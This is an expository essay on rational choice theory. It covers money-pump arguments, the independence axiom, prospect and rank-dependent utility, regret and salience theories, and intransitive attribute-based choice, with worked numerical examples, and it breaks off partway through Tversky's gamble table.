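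Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children suggests that the past can matter. The mother is indifferent about which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. After the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give it to Abigail. Gustafsson says that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat". That seems correct, but he then has to explain why it is rational to care about fairness and irrational to care about keeping one's resolutions. People who value steadfastness are unlikely to accept his answer.

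The mildest version of resolute choice is to follow a plan unless one prefers not to. This does not help an agent with cyclic preferences, because the agent prefers B at the third offer. It can help when the agent has no preference either way, which matters for money pumps that exploit incomplete preferences.

A resolute agent also needs a plan worth following. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if the agent would find at least one of the options acceptable when choosing from all of them together, and *vicious* if it would find none acceptable. An agent with a benign cycle can aim for an acceptable option and stick to it, but an agent with a vicious cycle has no acceptable option to aim for. Rabinowicz agrees that resolute agents avoid exploitation, but he doesn't think rationality requires anyone to be resolute, because he suspects that rationality applies to single actions and not to series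 of them.

Arif Ahmed proposed a different way to avoid the pump, *self-regulation*. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to an outcome it would have rejected in a direct choice among everything available at the start. Given a choice among A, B, C and A minus a penny, it would never take the last, so it refuses to pay in the upfront pump. It then takes C at the second offer. Gustafsson objects that the agent knew it would end up with C and preferred A minus a penny to C. Ahmed can reply that the agent has still avoided exploitation, but avoiding exploitation doesn't show that its preferences are rational.

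Gustafsson also designed a pump that self-regulation can't stop. The agent owns a token that will turn into gamble A, B or C with equal probability, and the dealer offers to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses, the dealer waits to see which gamble the token becomes and then offers, for two pennies, the gamble the agent prefers to that one. The agent will accept in every case, taking B if it has A, C if it has B and A if it has C. Refusing to pay at the start therefore gives it an equal chance of each gamble minus two pennies, while paying gives it an equal chance of each minus one, so it pays. Self-regulation doesn't help because the agent expects to end up with something worse than the token whatever it does. A resolute agent could still refuse both offers and lose nothing.

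So foresight and self-regulation both fail, and resolute choice works only if an agent can have a good reason to keep to a plan it would now prefer to break.

### Why ruling out cycles doesn't establish transitivity

Indifference can violate transitivity without any preference cycle, as in the example of the 1,000 cups of coffee. This is a problem for the money pump, and three cups are enough to show why. Suppose a drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one.

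Davidson and colleagues argued that someone like this will exchange the best cup for the worst through a series of equal swaps. But an indifferent person has no particular reason to make any of the swaps and can refuse them all.

The upfront pump fails as well. Suppose the drinker has three lumps, and the dealer first offers to leave for a penny, then offers to swap the three lumps for one, and finally offers to swap them for two. The drinker may accept or refuse the last offer, ending up with two lumps or three. Neither outcome is worse than one lump, and three lumps are better than one, so the drinker refuses the second offer. The drinker has no reason to pay at the first offer either.

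*Money-Pump Arguments* gives two ways to close the gap, both of which also rely on completeness, which needs a separate money-pump argument. One is to assume that a small charge always breaks a tie. If the drinker would pay more than two pennies to have three lumps instead of one, then she prefers three lumps minus two pennies to one lump. Because a penny breaks each tie, she also prefers one lump to two lumps minus a penny, and two lumps minus a penny to three lumps minus two pennies. These three preferences form a cycle, which the upfront pump can exploit.

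But this assumption is itself a form of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so a variant of the money pump against incomplete preferences applies.

The other way uses bets. Suppose a wheel can stop on red, blue or green, and three bets pay out cups of coffee with these numbers of lumps:

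| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The first bet is better than the second on red, and the drinker is indifferent between them on the other two colours. It seems rational to prefer a bet that is better on at least one colour and no worse on any, so the drinker prefers the first bet to the second. Likewise, the drinker prefers the second bet to the third because of green, and the third to the first because of blue. The drinker's preferences among the bets therefore form a cycle, even though those among the cups did not.

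Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, found two gaps in an earlier version of this argument. The drinker may believe that the wheel can't stop on red, whatever the dealer says. The drinker then no longer prefers the first bet to the second, so the cycle disappears.

His other objection is that preferences can depend on the event that decides the bet. He imagines a rock climber choosing between three Alpine peaks for next year, who doesn't know how fit they will be. All three climbs will be equally dull if the climber is in excellent shape, and equally horrendous if the climber is in mediocre shape. The climber prefers one peak to another only when their fitness is in between, and only if the heights are far enough apart. If fitness decides the bets, there is a single preference among them and no cycle. Mongin adds that using a wheel instead doesn't remove the uncertainty about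 fitness, which remains within each colour. He concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope.

Gustafsson's 2022 version may avoid the problem with the climber by allowing the prize on each colour to be uncertain, such as a climb in unknown physical condition. If the wheel has nothing to do with fitness, each climb is the same prospect on every colour, and the climber's overall preferences should still apply. An agent might still disbelieve the stated odds, since the dealer can't force anyone to accept them.

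### An endless series of offers

Some critics think that money-pump arguments prove too much, because a dealer with infinitely many offers could also exploit an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the agent has A and prefers more money to less, which is surely not irrational. The dealer offers to add a pound, then another, and so on forever. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has received, but if it accepts every offer, it has to return all the money and pay a penny as well. Each offer looks worth accepting, yet an agent that accepts them all ends up with A minus a penny.

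Gustafsson argues that foresight prevents this. If rationality required the agent to accept every offer, the agent would know at the start that accepting the first one leads to A minus a penny. Accepting it would then be irrational, which is a contradiction. To show that accepting every offer isn't even permissible, he needs a further rule that forbids an option if it could lead by rational choices to something worse than any rational result of the alternative.

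This doesn't determine where the agent should stop. If it plans to leave after a million pounds, it will have no reason to leave once it has them, since the next pound is just as good as the last. It could stop at random, with a small probability at each offer, but when the result was to stop, it would be tempted to randomise again. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the agent should leave with A at the beginning, because any later stopping point is arbitrary.

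This result is uncomfortable because the agent turns down free money. He accepts it by distinguishing exploitation from missing out on a gain. Whatever the agent does, it forgoes something it could have had, but it doesn't have to pay for what it already owned. He needs the same distinction to reject John Cantwell's easier pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences always pays for some option it could have had for free, though not necessarily the one it started with. If that were enough to show irrationality, the endless series would show that wanting more money is irrational too.

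## Risk and the independence axiom: expected utility and prospect theory

An agent can avoid every preference cycle and still not maximise expected utility. If its preferences are complete and transitive, an observer can give each gamble a score that matches the agent's ranking, but the scores may depend on the probabilities in almost any way. The independence axiom restricts this dependence, and many people violate it.

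### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences among gambles. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if some utility function u on the outcomes makes the agent always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility. For a gamble that pays x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, that is

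p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The square-root chooser illustrates the proof. Among the three gambles, the best outcome is £18 and the worst is £0. Continuity means that every sum in between is exactly as good as some chance of £18. For £4 that chance was 47%, and for £8 it is 67%. Independence means the chooser can replace each prize with its equivalent chance, whatever else the gamble contains. Gamble B, a 60% chance of £8, becomes a 40% chance of £18 (60% of 67%). C becomes a 47% chance, and A is already a 30% chance. The gambles now differ only in the odds of winning £18, so the chooser must rank them C, B, A. The three percentages are the expected utilities, on a scale where £0 has utility 0 and £18 has utility 1.

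Without independence, the replacement step fails. £8 for certain might be as good as a 67% chance of £18, but £8 on 60 tickets might not be as good as £18 on 40 tickets.

The theorem also makes utility numbers more informative. When utilities were used only to rank options, 3, 2 and 1 did as well as 2.00, 1.70 and 1.27. In an expected-utility calculation, the observer can change only the zero and the unit of u, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other changes can reorder the gambles. For example, squaring the square-root utilities turns them back into pounds and reverses the order.

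Continuity has a weaker defence than the other axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson offers what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for it. A person who thinks that no chance of dying is worth $10 would pay $10 to remove any risk of death, however tiny. A dealer could keep charging them $10 to remove smaller and smaller risks. Gustafsson admits that this may be less clearly irrational than paying for something one could have kept for free.

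### Two patterns that break independence

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. Most (80%) took the certain 3,000. But when the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% took the chance of 4,000. Economists call this reversal the *common-ratio effect*, because the second pair divides both probabilities by four, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

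No utility function fits both majority choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) to be greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second requires 0.25 × u(3,000) to be less than 0.2 × u(4,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives the opposite of the first requirement. The choices violate independence because each option in the second pair is the corresponding option in the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of winning nothing.

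The French economist Maurice Allais had published a related example in 1953. In terms of 100 numbered tickets, it looks like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safe | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Choice 1, risky | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| Choice 2, safe | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Choice 2, risky | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Many people choose the safe option in choice 1 and the risky one in choice 2. Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same amount under both options, so by independence they should not affect which option the person prefers. The two choices are identical on the remaining eleven tickets.

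Experts do this too. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a version in which the payoffs depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing. In the second, both options paid nothing instead of $25,000 on a fall or a small rise, and 77% preferred the bet on $75,000. Just over half (53%) made both choices.

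Carelessness could explain part of the common-ratio effect. Cutting the probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so people who prefer the safe option will pick the risky one by mistake more often. McGranaghan and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and found little sign of the effect when they asked people to value the gambles in money instead of choosing between them.

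Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, agreed that earlier data couldn't rule out mistakes. They had 115 students make each of 18 choices eleven times, and recorded how long every choice took. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the experimenters counted a preference as established only if, for every time limit, the student had chosen one option within that limit at least as often as the other. Nearly 90% of the preferences met this test. Counting only these, 52% to 65% of students preferred the riskier gamble at the reduced odds, depending on the sums involved, but only 9% to 14% did when the safe option was certain. Mistakes can't easily explain a gap that large. The evidence for the Allais pattern was weaker, with a significant difference in two sets of gambles and none in a third.

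### Prospect theory and the dominated gamble

Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to describe choices like these. It makes two changes to expected utility. A value function v applies to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person already has, instead of to total wealth. A decision weight w(p) also replaces each probability p. For a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, the 1979 score is

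V = w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y).

If the gamble is certain to pay at least y, and x is larger, the formula is instead V = v(y) + w(p)[v(x) − v(y)]. The value function flattens as gains or losses grow, and is steeper for losses than for gains. The weights are higher than small probabilities and lower than moderate and large ones.

Weighting each probability separately can make the theory favour a worse gamble. Suppose one gamble pays £10 on 20 tickets out of 100, while another pays £10 on ten of those tickets and £9.50 on the other ten. The second is *dominated*: it is never better and sometimes worse. But under the weighting formula from the 1992 version of the theory (the 1979 paper gave none), a 20% chance gets a weight of about 0.26, while two separate 10% chances get about 0.19 each, or 0.37 together. With the 1992 value function as well, the dominated gamble scores 2.76 and the better one 1.98.

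Kahneman and Tversky avoided this result by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before scoring the rest, but this can produce a cycle. A certain £2.50 scores 2.24, so a person would choose the dominated gamble over £2.50, and £2.50 over the better gamble. Choosing between the two gambles, however, the person would notice the dominance and take the better one.

The economist John Quiggin found a more satisfactory repair in 1982, now called *rank-dependent utility*. It weights the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, instead of the chance of the outcome itself. An outcome's weight is

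w(probability of that outcome or better) − w(probability of something better).

In the example, the £10 prize on ten tickets has weight w(0.1), or 0.19, and the £9.50 prize has weight w(0.2) − w(0.1), or 0.07. Splitting the winning tickets no longer increases their total weight, and the dominated gamble scores 1.95, just below the better gamble's 1.98.

Rearranging the sum shows why a dominating gamble never scores lower. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, …, xₙ, the score is u(x₁) plus, for each later outcome xᵢ, the step u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁) multiplied by w(probability of xᵢ or better). A dominating gamble is at least as likely to yield each xᵢ or better, so none of these terms can be smaller. If w(p) = p, the formula is expected utility.

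*Cumulative prospect theory*, the 1992 version, uses Quiggin's method separately for gains and losses, ranking losses from the worst upwards. Tversky and Kahneman used these formulas:

- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses
- w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

In one experiment, 25 graduate students chose between gambles and a range of certain sums. The median valuation of a 10% chance of $50 was $9, well above its average payoff of $5, but the median for a 90% chance was only $37, below its average of $45. For losses, these attitudes to risk reversed. Individual answers were noisy, with an average correlation of only 0.55 between a student's valuations of the same gamble in different sessions.

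### Scoring the gambles

With these parameters, the three gambles come out as follows:

| Gamble | Value of the prize | Decision weight | Score | Equally good certain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (£18 at 30%) | 12.72 | 0.318 | 4.05 | £4.90 |
| B (£8 at 60%) | 6.23 | 0.474 | 2.95 | £3.42 |
| C (£4 for certain) | 3.39 | 1 | 3.39 | £4.00 |

The order is A, C, B. It differs from the square-root chooser's C, B, A, but it is still transitive because each gamble has one fixed score. At most 34 of the 100 people who faced these gambles chose in this order. The theory can also produce the most common order, C, B, A, if the value function flattens faster, for example with an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.88.

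An expected-utility maximiser could also rank the gambles A, C, B, as the person who needs £18 for the train home showed, so that order alone doesn't refute expected utility. A mixture is a better test: if the gambles pay only when a coin lands heads, the scores become 2.89 for A, 1.98 for B and 1.42 for C. B now ranks above C, a reversal that no expected-utility maximiser would make.

The same thing happens in the common-ratio case:

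| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1,148 |
| 4,000 at 80% | 898 |
| 3,000 at 25% | 334 |
| 4,000 at 20% | 386 |

The value of 3,000 is about 78% of the value of 4,000. Going from certainty to an 80% chance reduces the decision weight to 61% of what it was, so the certain 3,000 is preferred. Going from a 25% chance to a 20% chance reduces the weight only to 90% of what it was, so the 20% chance of 4,000 is preferred.

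The parameters fit Allais's own example less well. With them, the chance of $5 million is so attractive that the theory predicts that people will choose the risky option in both choices. The theory can reproduce the Allais pattern in this example only if the value function flattens much faster than the median student's did.

### Paying to fix a plan

The upfront pump for cycles can't exploit someone who uses cumulative prospect theory with a fixed reference point, because that person's preferences contain no cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a different pump for violations of independence.

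Suppose the agent holds a voucher and is waiting for a light that will turn green with probability 1/4. If the light turns green, the voucher becomes an 80% chance of 4,000. Otherwise it becomes worthless. The voucher is therefore initially a 20% chance of 4,000. The agent knows that if the light turns green, a dealer will offer a guaranteed 3,000 for the voucher.

An agent with foresight predicts that it will accept the later offer, since it prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. If it does nothing now, it therefore has a 25% chance of 3,000, but it would rather have a 20% chance of 4,000. So when the dealer offers to cancel the later offer for a small fee, the agent pays, even though it could have had the same chance of 4,000 for free by declining both offers. With the 1992 parameters, and a fee due only if the agent wins, it would agree to give up about 600 of the 4,000.

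The agent has to multiply the probabilities of the two stages, which people often don't do. Kahneman and Tversky described a similar two-stage game to 141 people and asked them to choose before it began. Although the overall chances were 25% for 3,000 and 20% for 4,000, 78% chose the 3,000, apparently ignoring the first stage. These people plan to do what they will later want to do, so the dealer can't collect a fee from them.

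The Allais pattern is also exploitable. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, the agent must choose between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Preferring the million conflicts with taking the risky option in choice 2, while preferring the gamble conflicts with taking the safe option in choice 1. A dealer can build the same kind of money pump in either case, and Gustafsson has another that works even if the agent prefers neither.

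The money pump is less effective when mixing turns a preference into indifference instead of reversing it, but the theorem needs a version of independence that rules this out too. Gustafsson responds by making the preferred gamble very slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers it on its own but prefers the other gamble in the mixture. This turns the indifference into a reversal, but the argument then also requires completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle.

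### Hammond's defence and three replies

The economist Peter Hammond gave a more general defence of independence in a 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. He assumed that an agent's choices depend only on their possible consequences. The agent should therefore choose at any stage as if the decision were starting there. It should also end up with the same gambles whether it decides one step at a time or chooses a complete plan at the start. Hammond showed that an agent that meets these requirements in every finite decision problem must satisfy independence, and that adding continuity gives expected utility.

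In the voucher example, the agent takes 3,000 if it chooses afresh at the green light, but keeps the chance of 4,000 if it chooses a complete plan at the start. These choices conflict, so an agent with common-ratio preferences has to give up one of Hammond's requirements.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the requirement to start afresh. If the agent didn't evaluate the parts of a gamble separately before the light changed, he saw no reason for it to do so afterwards. It has already borne the 75% risk of getting nothing, and that risk can still affect how it values what remains. At the green light, the agent still sees the voucher as part of a 20% chance of 4,000. It still prefers the gamble, so it refuses the 3,000 and never needs to pay the fee.

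This is consistent, but it requires the agent to keep track of past risks that never materialised. Two people with identical prospects may choose differently because one of them was nearly left with nothing an hour ago. Machina's approach must also specify how far back to look, since everyone has survived many earlier risks.

Edward McClennen's resolute agent also keeps the voucher, but only because that was its plan. If it considered the choice afresh, it would prefer the 3,000. McClennen can point out that his agent follows the plan it likes best and pays nothing, so an agent can avoid exploitation without satisfying independence. Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice also apply here.

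Lara Buchak defends the preferences themselves in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks a rational person can care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is, as well as its average utility. Her formula has the same form as rank-dependent utility, but she proposes it as a standard of rational choice, while Kahneman and Tversky were describing behaviour. Suppose the weight on a probability is its square, and $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million. In Allais's first choice, the safe option scores 1 and the risky one 0.99. In the second, the safe option scores 0.012 and the risky one 0.02. This person chooses as Allais predicted without misjudging any probability. If Buchak is right, paying the voucher fee may be a reasonable way to prevent a later choice that the agent doesn't want to make.

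Describing the outcomes more finely could remove some violations. A person who would be miserable about ending up with nothing after refusing a certain 3,000 has a reason to treat that outcome as worse than losing a long shot, and expected utility can then accommodate both common-ratio choices. It can't accommodate them for someone who feels no such misery and just dislikes giving up certainty. For that person, the pump shows that common-ratio preferences are costly when combined with foresight and a habit of starting afresh. Hammond and Gustafsson blame the preferences, but the pump alone doesn't show that the preferences are at fault.

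### When the reference point moves

Cumulative prospect theory gives transitive preferences only while the reference point stays the same. Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden (2008), in *Third-generation prospect theory*, extended it to people who already own a gamble and might sell or exchange it. Their reference point can be a gamble h, and they score an alternative f by comparing the two in each state of the world s:

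V(f, h) = the sum over all states of W(s) × v(f(s) − h(s)),

where W(s) is a rank-dependent weight based on the size of the gain or loss in that state. The same two gambles can therefore rank differently depending on which one the person owns.

Often this just makes people reluctant to trade. Someone with ticket 1 in a £100 lottery who swaps it for ticket 2 gains £100 if ticket 2 wins and loses £100 if ticket 1 does. Since losses count for more than gains, the person keeps ticket 1, but would have kept ticket 2 if they had started with that. Schmidt and colleagues cite experiments in which people usually refused such swaps, even when offered a small payment to accept.

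A moving reference point can also produce a cycle. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win £100, and a seller offers them one at a time for £1 each. With the 1992 parameters, a 1% chance of gaining £99 scores 3.15 and a 99% chance of losing £1 scores −2.13, so the agent buys the first ticket. If it then treats that ticket as part of what it already has, the next purchase has the same score. A short-sighted agent therefore buys all 100 tickets, paying £100 for a certain £100. It prefers each purchase to stopping, yet finishes with the wealth it started with. It would also buy all the tickets at £1.50 each and lose £50.

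If the agent measured everything from its original position, it would buy one ticket at £1.50 and stop, because two tickets together score lower than having no tickets. Whether its preferences form a cycle therefore depends on when it starts to treat a purchase as something it already owns. Tversky and Kahneman place that step in an earlier stage of the decision, called framing, and say that no formal theory of framing is available.

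## Procedures that compare options directly: regret, salience and attribute rules

The ticket buyer in the last example scores each purchase against what they already own. In some other theories, people never score an option by itself. They compare two options directly and weigh the differences. Someone who decides this way can choose in a cycle, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, trace the general form to a 1974 paper by the economist Wayne Shafer. A function v takes two options and returns a number. The person prefers x to y if v(x, y) is positive, prefers y if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. The function must satisfy v(x, y) = −v(y, x), so that the order of the options doesn't affect the preference.

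Every procedure with fixed scores is a special case in which v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), so its preferences are transitive. If v doesn't split into two scores, v(x, z) may be unrelated to v(x, y) and v(y, z), and transitivity can fail. For example, if a child picks rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock, a v equal to 1 for each of those pairs represents the choices, even though they aren't transitive.

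### Regret theory

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and, separately, the decision theorist David Bell proposed that people compare what they get with what the rejected option would have paid. Bell's paper, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggests that expected utility may appear to fail because money doesn't fully describe an outcome. People who learn that another option would have been better may feel a loss, and may give up some money to avoid that feeling. On this view, £8 on ticket 12 is a worse outcome if the rejected gamble would have paid £18 than if it would have paid £4.

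Let r(x, y) be the value of getting x when the other gamble would have paid y. It is positive if x is larger and negative if y is. Regret theory averages it over the states of the world:

v(A, B) = the sum over all states s of p(s) × r(A(s), B(s)).

Loomes and colleagues add a condition called *regret aversion*, which requires r(x, z) to be greater than r(x, y) + r(y, z) whenever x > y > z. One large gap then counts for more than two smaller gaps that cover the same distance. If the two sides were always equal, r would be a difference between utilities and the theory would reduce to expected utility. According to *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021), preferences based on regret are transitive only in that case.

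To apply this to the three gambles, suppose a person values a sum of money at its 0.8th power, so that £18 is worth 10.10, £8 is worth 5.28 and £4 is worth 3.03. Let r be the square of the difference between two values, with a minus sign if the difference is negative. Each entry below is a square multiplied by the probability of those tickets:

| Comparison | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 | Total | Preferred |
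|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +6.968 | −8.357 | 0 | −1.389 | B |
| B against C | +1.514 | +1.514 | −3.676 | −0.648 | C |
| A against C | +14.979 | −2.757 | −3.676 | +8.546 | A |

The person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Without the squaring, the same values give expected utilities of 3.17 for B, 3.03 for C and very slightly less for A, which rank the options consistently as B, then C, then A. Squaring helps A against C because it makes the gap between £18 and £4 count for 49.9, while the gaps from £18 to £8 and from £8 to £4 together count for only 28.3.

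With these gambles, regret aversion rules out a cycle in the other direction, which would need v(A, B), v(B, C) and v(C, A) all to be positive. Their sum is r(18, 8) + r(8, 4) − r(18, 4) on tickets 1–30 and r(8, 4) + r(4, 0) − r(8, 0) on tickets 31–60. Regret aversion makes both negative, and the sum is zero on the other tickets. Of the 18 people whose choices formed a cycle, 16 had the cycle that the theory allows. Someone with that cycle should also value A at more than £4 and B at less, despite choosing B over A. This is how regret theory explains reversals between choosing and pricing.

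The preferences also depend on which tickets win. If A paid its £18 on tickets 71–100 instead of 1–30, its chance of winning would be the same, but A and B would never both win. The total for A against B would then be +13.87, and the person would rank the gambles A, C, B with no cycle. Under expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, this change would not affect the person's preferences.

Fishburn's *Nontransitive Preferences* describes a related form, *skew-symmetric bilinear utility*, for gambles without shared tickets. It compares every payoff of one gamble with every payoff of the other and weights each pair by the product of their probabilities. With the same r, A beats B by 4.72, so this version also gives the order A, C, B, though other gambles can still produce a cycle.

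Tickets that pay the same under both gambles add nothing to v. Regret theory therefore can't produce Allais's reversal in the 100-ticket version, where the two choices differ only in what both options pay on tickets 12–100. If a coin is tossed before each of the three gambles and tails pays nothing, every total is halved and the cycle remains. Sugden's *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993) derived a form of the theory from axioms much like Savage's for expected utility, but without transitivity. Rank-dependent utility instead keeps transitivity and gives up independence.

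### Small stakes and large ones

The person in the worked example, who cycles over sums below £20, would also cycle over sums as large as a pension. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies every total by about 63,000 and changes no signs.

Bikhchandani and Segal prove a much more general result about *linear regret*, the version that averages r using the probabilities. If a person with these preferences doesn't maximise expected utility, there are cycles among gambles very close to any given gamble, and also among gambles as far apart as one likes.

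The proof takes one cycle of preferences and builds it into other gambles. Suppose three gambles pay (£18, £8, £0), (£0, £18, £8) and (£8, £0, £18) on three equally likely tickets. The person in the example prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Now take any other gamble and make three versions of it, each using the payoffs from one of these gambles on the same three tickets in a million. The versions are almost identical, and the person still cycles because the unchanged tickets cancel out. To get a cycle among very different gambles, let each version also pay £1 million on a different third of the remaining tickets. The million-pound gains and losses cancel in every comparison, so the person's preference still depends only on the payoffs from the original three tickets.

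Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that real people are like this. They point out that experiments typically involve less than $50, and they expect people to take more care with investments and insurance. So they built a non-linear model in which only similar gambles can form cycles. The distance between two gambles is found by squaring the payoff differences, averaging them over the states, and taking the square root. If the distance is above a threshold, the person prefers the gamble with the higher average payoff, but below it the cubes of the differences also affect the choice.

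Suppose the threshold is £100 and three gambles pay (−£10, £0, £10), (£0, £10, −£10) and (£10, −£10, £0) in three equally likely states. The first gamble pays £10 less than the second in two states and £20 more in the other. These differences average zero, but the cube of 20 outweighs the other two cubes, so the person prefers the first. For the same reason, the person prefers the second to the third and the third to the first, which completes the cycle. If every £10 becomes £1,000, the gambles are too far apart for the cubes to count, and the person is indifferent among them.

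The model shows that cycles in the laboratory needn't imply cycles in large financial decisions, but it doesn't show that people actually stop cycling when the stakes rise. Bikhchandani and Segal also constructed a model with the opposite pattern, in which only gambles that are far apart form cycles.

### Salience theory

In 2012 the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed that people give more weight to the states in which the payoffs contrast most. One formula for this contrast, or *salience*, divides the difference between two payoffs by their sum plus a small constant. The person ranks the states from most to least salient and multiplies the probability of the first by δ, the second by δ², and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. They then add up the payoff differences, each multiplied by its state's weight.

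When A is compared with B, for example, £0 against £8 is more salient than £18 against £8, even though the gap is smaller. With δ = 0.7, the weighted sum is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−8) + 0.49 × 0.3 × 10 = −0.21, so the person prefers B to A. The full order is B, A, C. No value of δ produces a cycle among these three gambles.

Salience theory can cycle elsewhere because the ranking of the states changes from one pair of options to the next. An example from Fishburn shows this. Four options each pay the same four prizes, in four equally likely states:

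| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Second | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Third | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Fourth | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Anyone who maximises expected utility is indifferent among the four options. But the first option beats the second by $1,000 in three states and loses by $3,000 in the other. In salience theory, the $3,000 loss stands out most and outweighs the three gains for any δ below 1. A person who chooses this way therefore prefers the second option to the first and, by the same reasoning, the third to the second, the fourth to the third, and the first to the fourth. Fishburn points out that fear of severe regret would produce the same cycle, while someone who counts the states in which each option is better would cycle the other way.

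### Comparing attribute by attribute

The psychologist Amos Tversky had already studied the same kind of comparison, with attributes instead of states. His *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) contrasts two ways of choosing between, say, two job applicants. An employer can give each applicant an overall score and compare the scores, or compare the applicants' intelligence, then their experience, and add up the advantages and disadvantages. The second method is often easier because each comparison uses a single scale. Tversky thought that the way people receive information affects which method they use. Voters are more likely to score candidates as a whole if each gives a separate speech on all the issues, and more likely to compare them point by point if a debate takes the issues in turn.

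His *additive-difference model* describes the second method:

v(x, y) = φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)).

Here uᵢ gives the value of an option's level on attribute i, and φᵢ turns a difference in value into an advantage or disadvantage. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and reversing the sign of a difference reverses the sign of φᵢ without changing its size. If every φᵢ is a straight line through zero, the formula can be rearranged into one score for each option, and the two methods always give the same result.

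Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which the preferences are always transitive. Suppose instead that a person squares each difference, then compares the total for the attributes where one option is better with the total for those where it is worse. If x beats y by 3 and 4 on two attributes and loses by 5 on the third, the person is indifferent, because 9 + 16 = 25. If y beats z by 4 and 3 on the same two attributes and loses by 5 on the third, the person is again indifferent. But x then beats z by 7 and 7 and loses by 10. Since 49 + 49 is less than 100, the person prefers z to x, whereas transitivity requires indifference.

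Transitivity always holds with one attribute, and with two it holds if the two functions differ only by a change of scale. The theorem also covers the regret calculation, with states in place of attributes. Someone who squares differences can't cycle among gambles that involve only two states, so the three columns of tickets in the running example are the fewest that could produce the cycle.

Tversky gives an example from outside the laboratory, in which a man sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference, and he then adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. After adding other options he ends up with a $2,593 car, and realises he would rather have the simple one than pay $504 for all the extras.

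A cruder rule counts each attribute equally and picks the option that is better on more of them. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Under this rule, the first beats the second on intelligence and money, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and money. Fishburn reports that 17 students chose in this cycle. The cycle has the same structure as Condorcet's voting paradox, in which one majority of voters prefers x to y, another majority prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x.

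### Ignoring small differences

For his experiments, Tversky used an extreme case of the additive-difference model, the *lexicographic semiorder*. A person using this rule compares the options on the most important attribute first and chooses by it if the difference between them is large enough. Otherwise they go on to the next attribute. An employer who knows that IQ scores are unreliable might treat applicants within three points of each other as equally bright and hire the more experienced one.

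Tversky built five gambles to catch people using such a rule:

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

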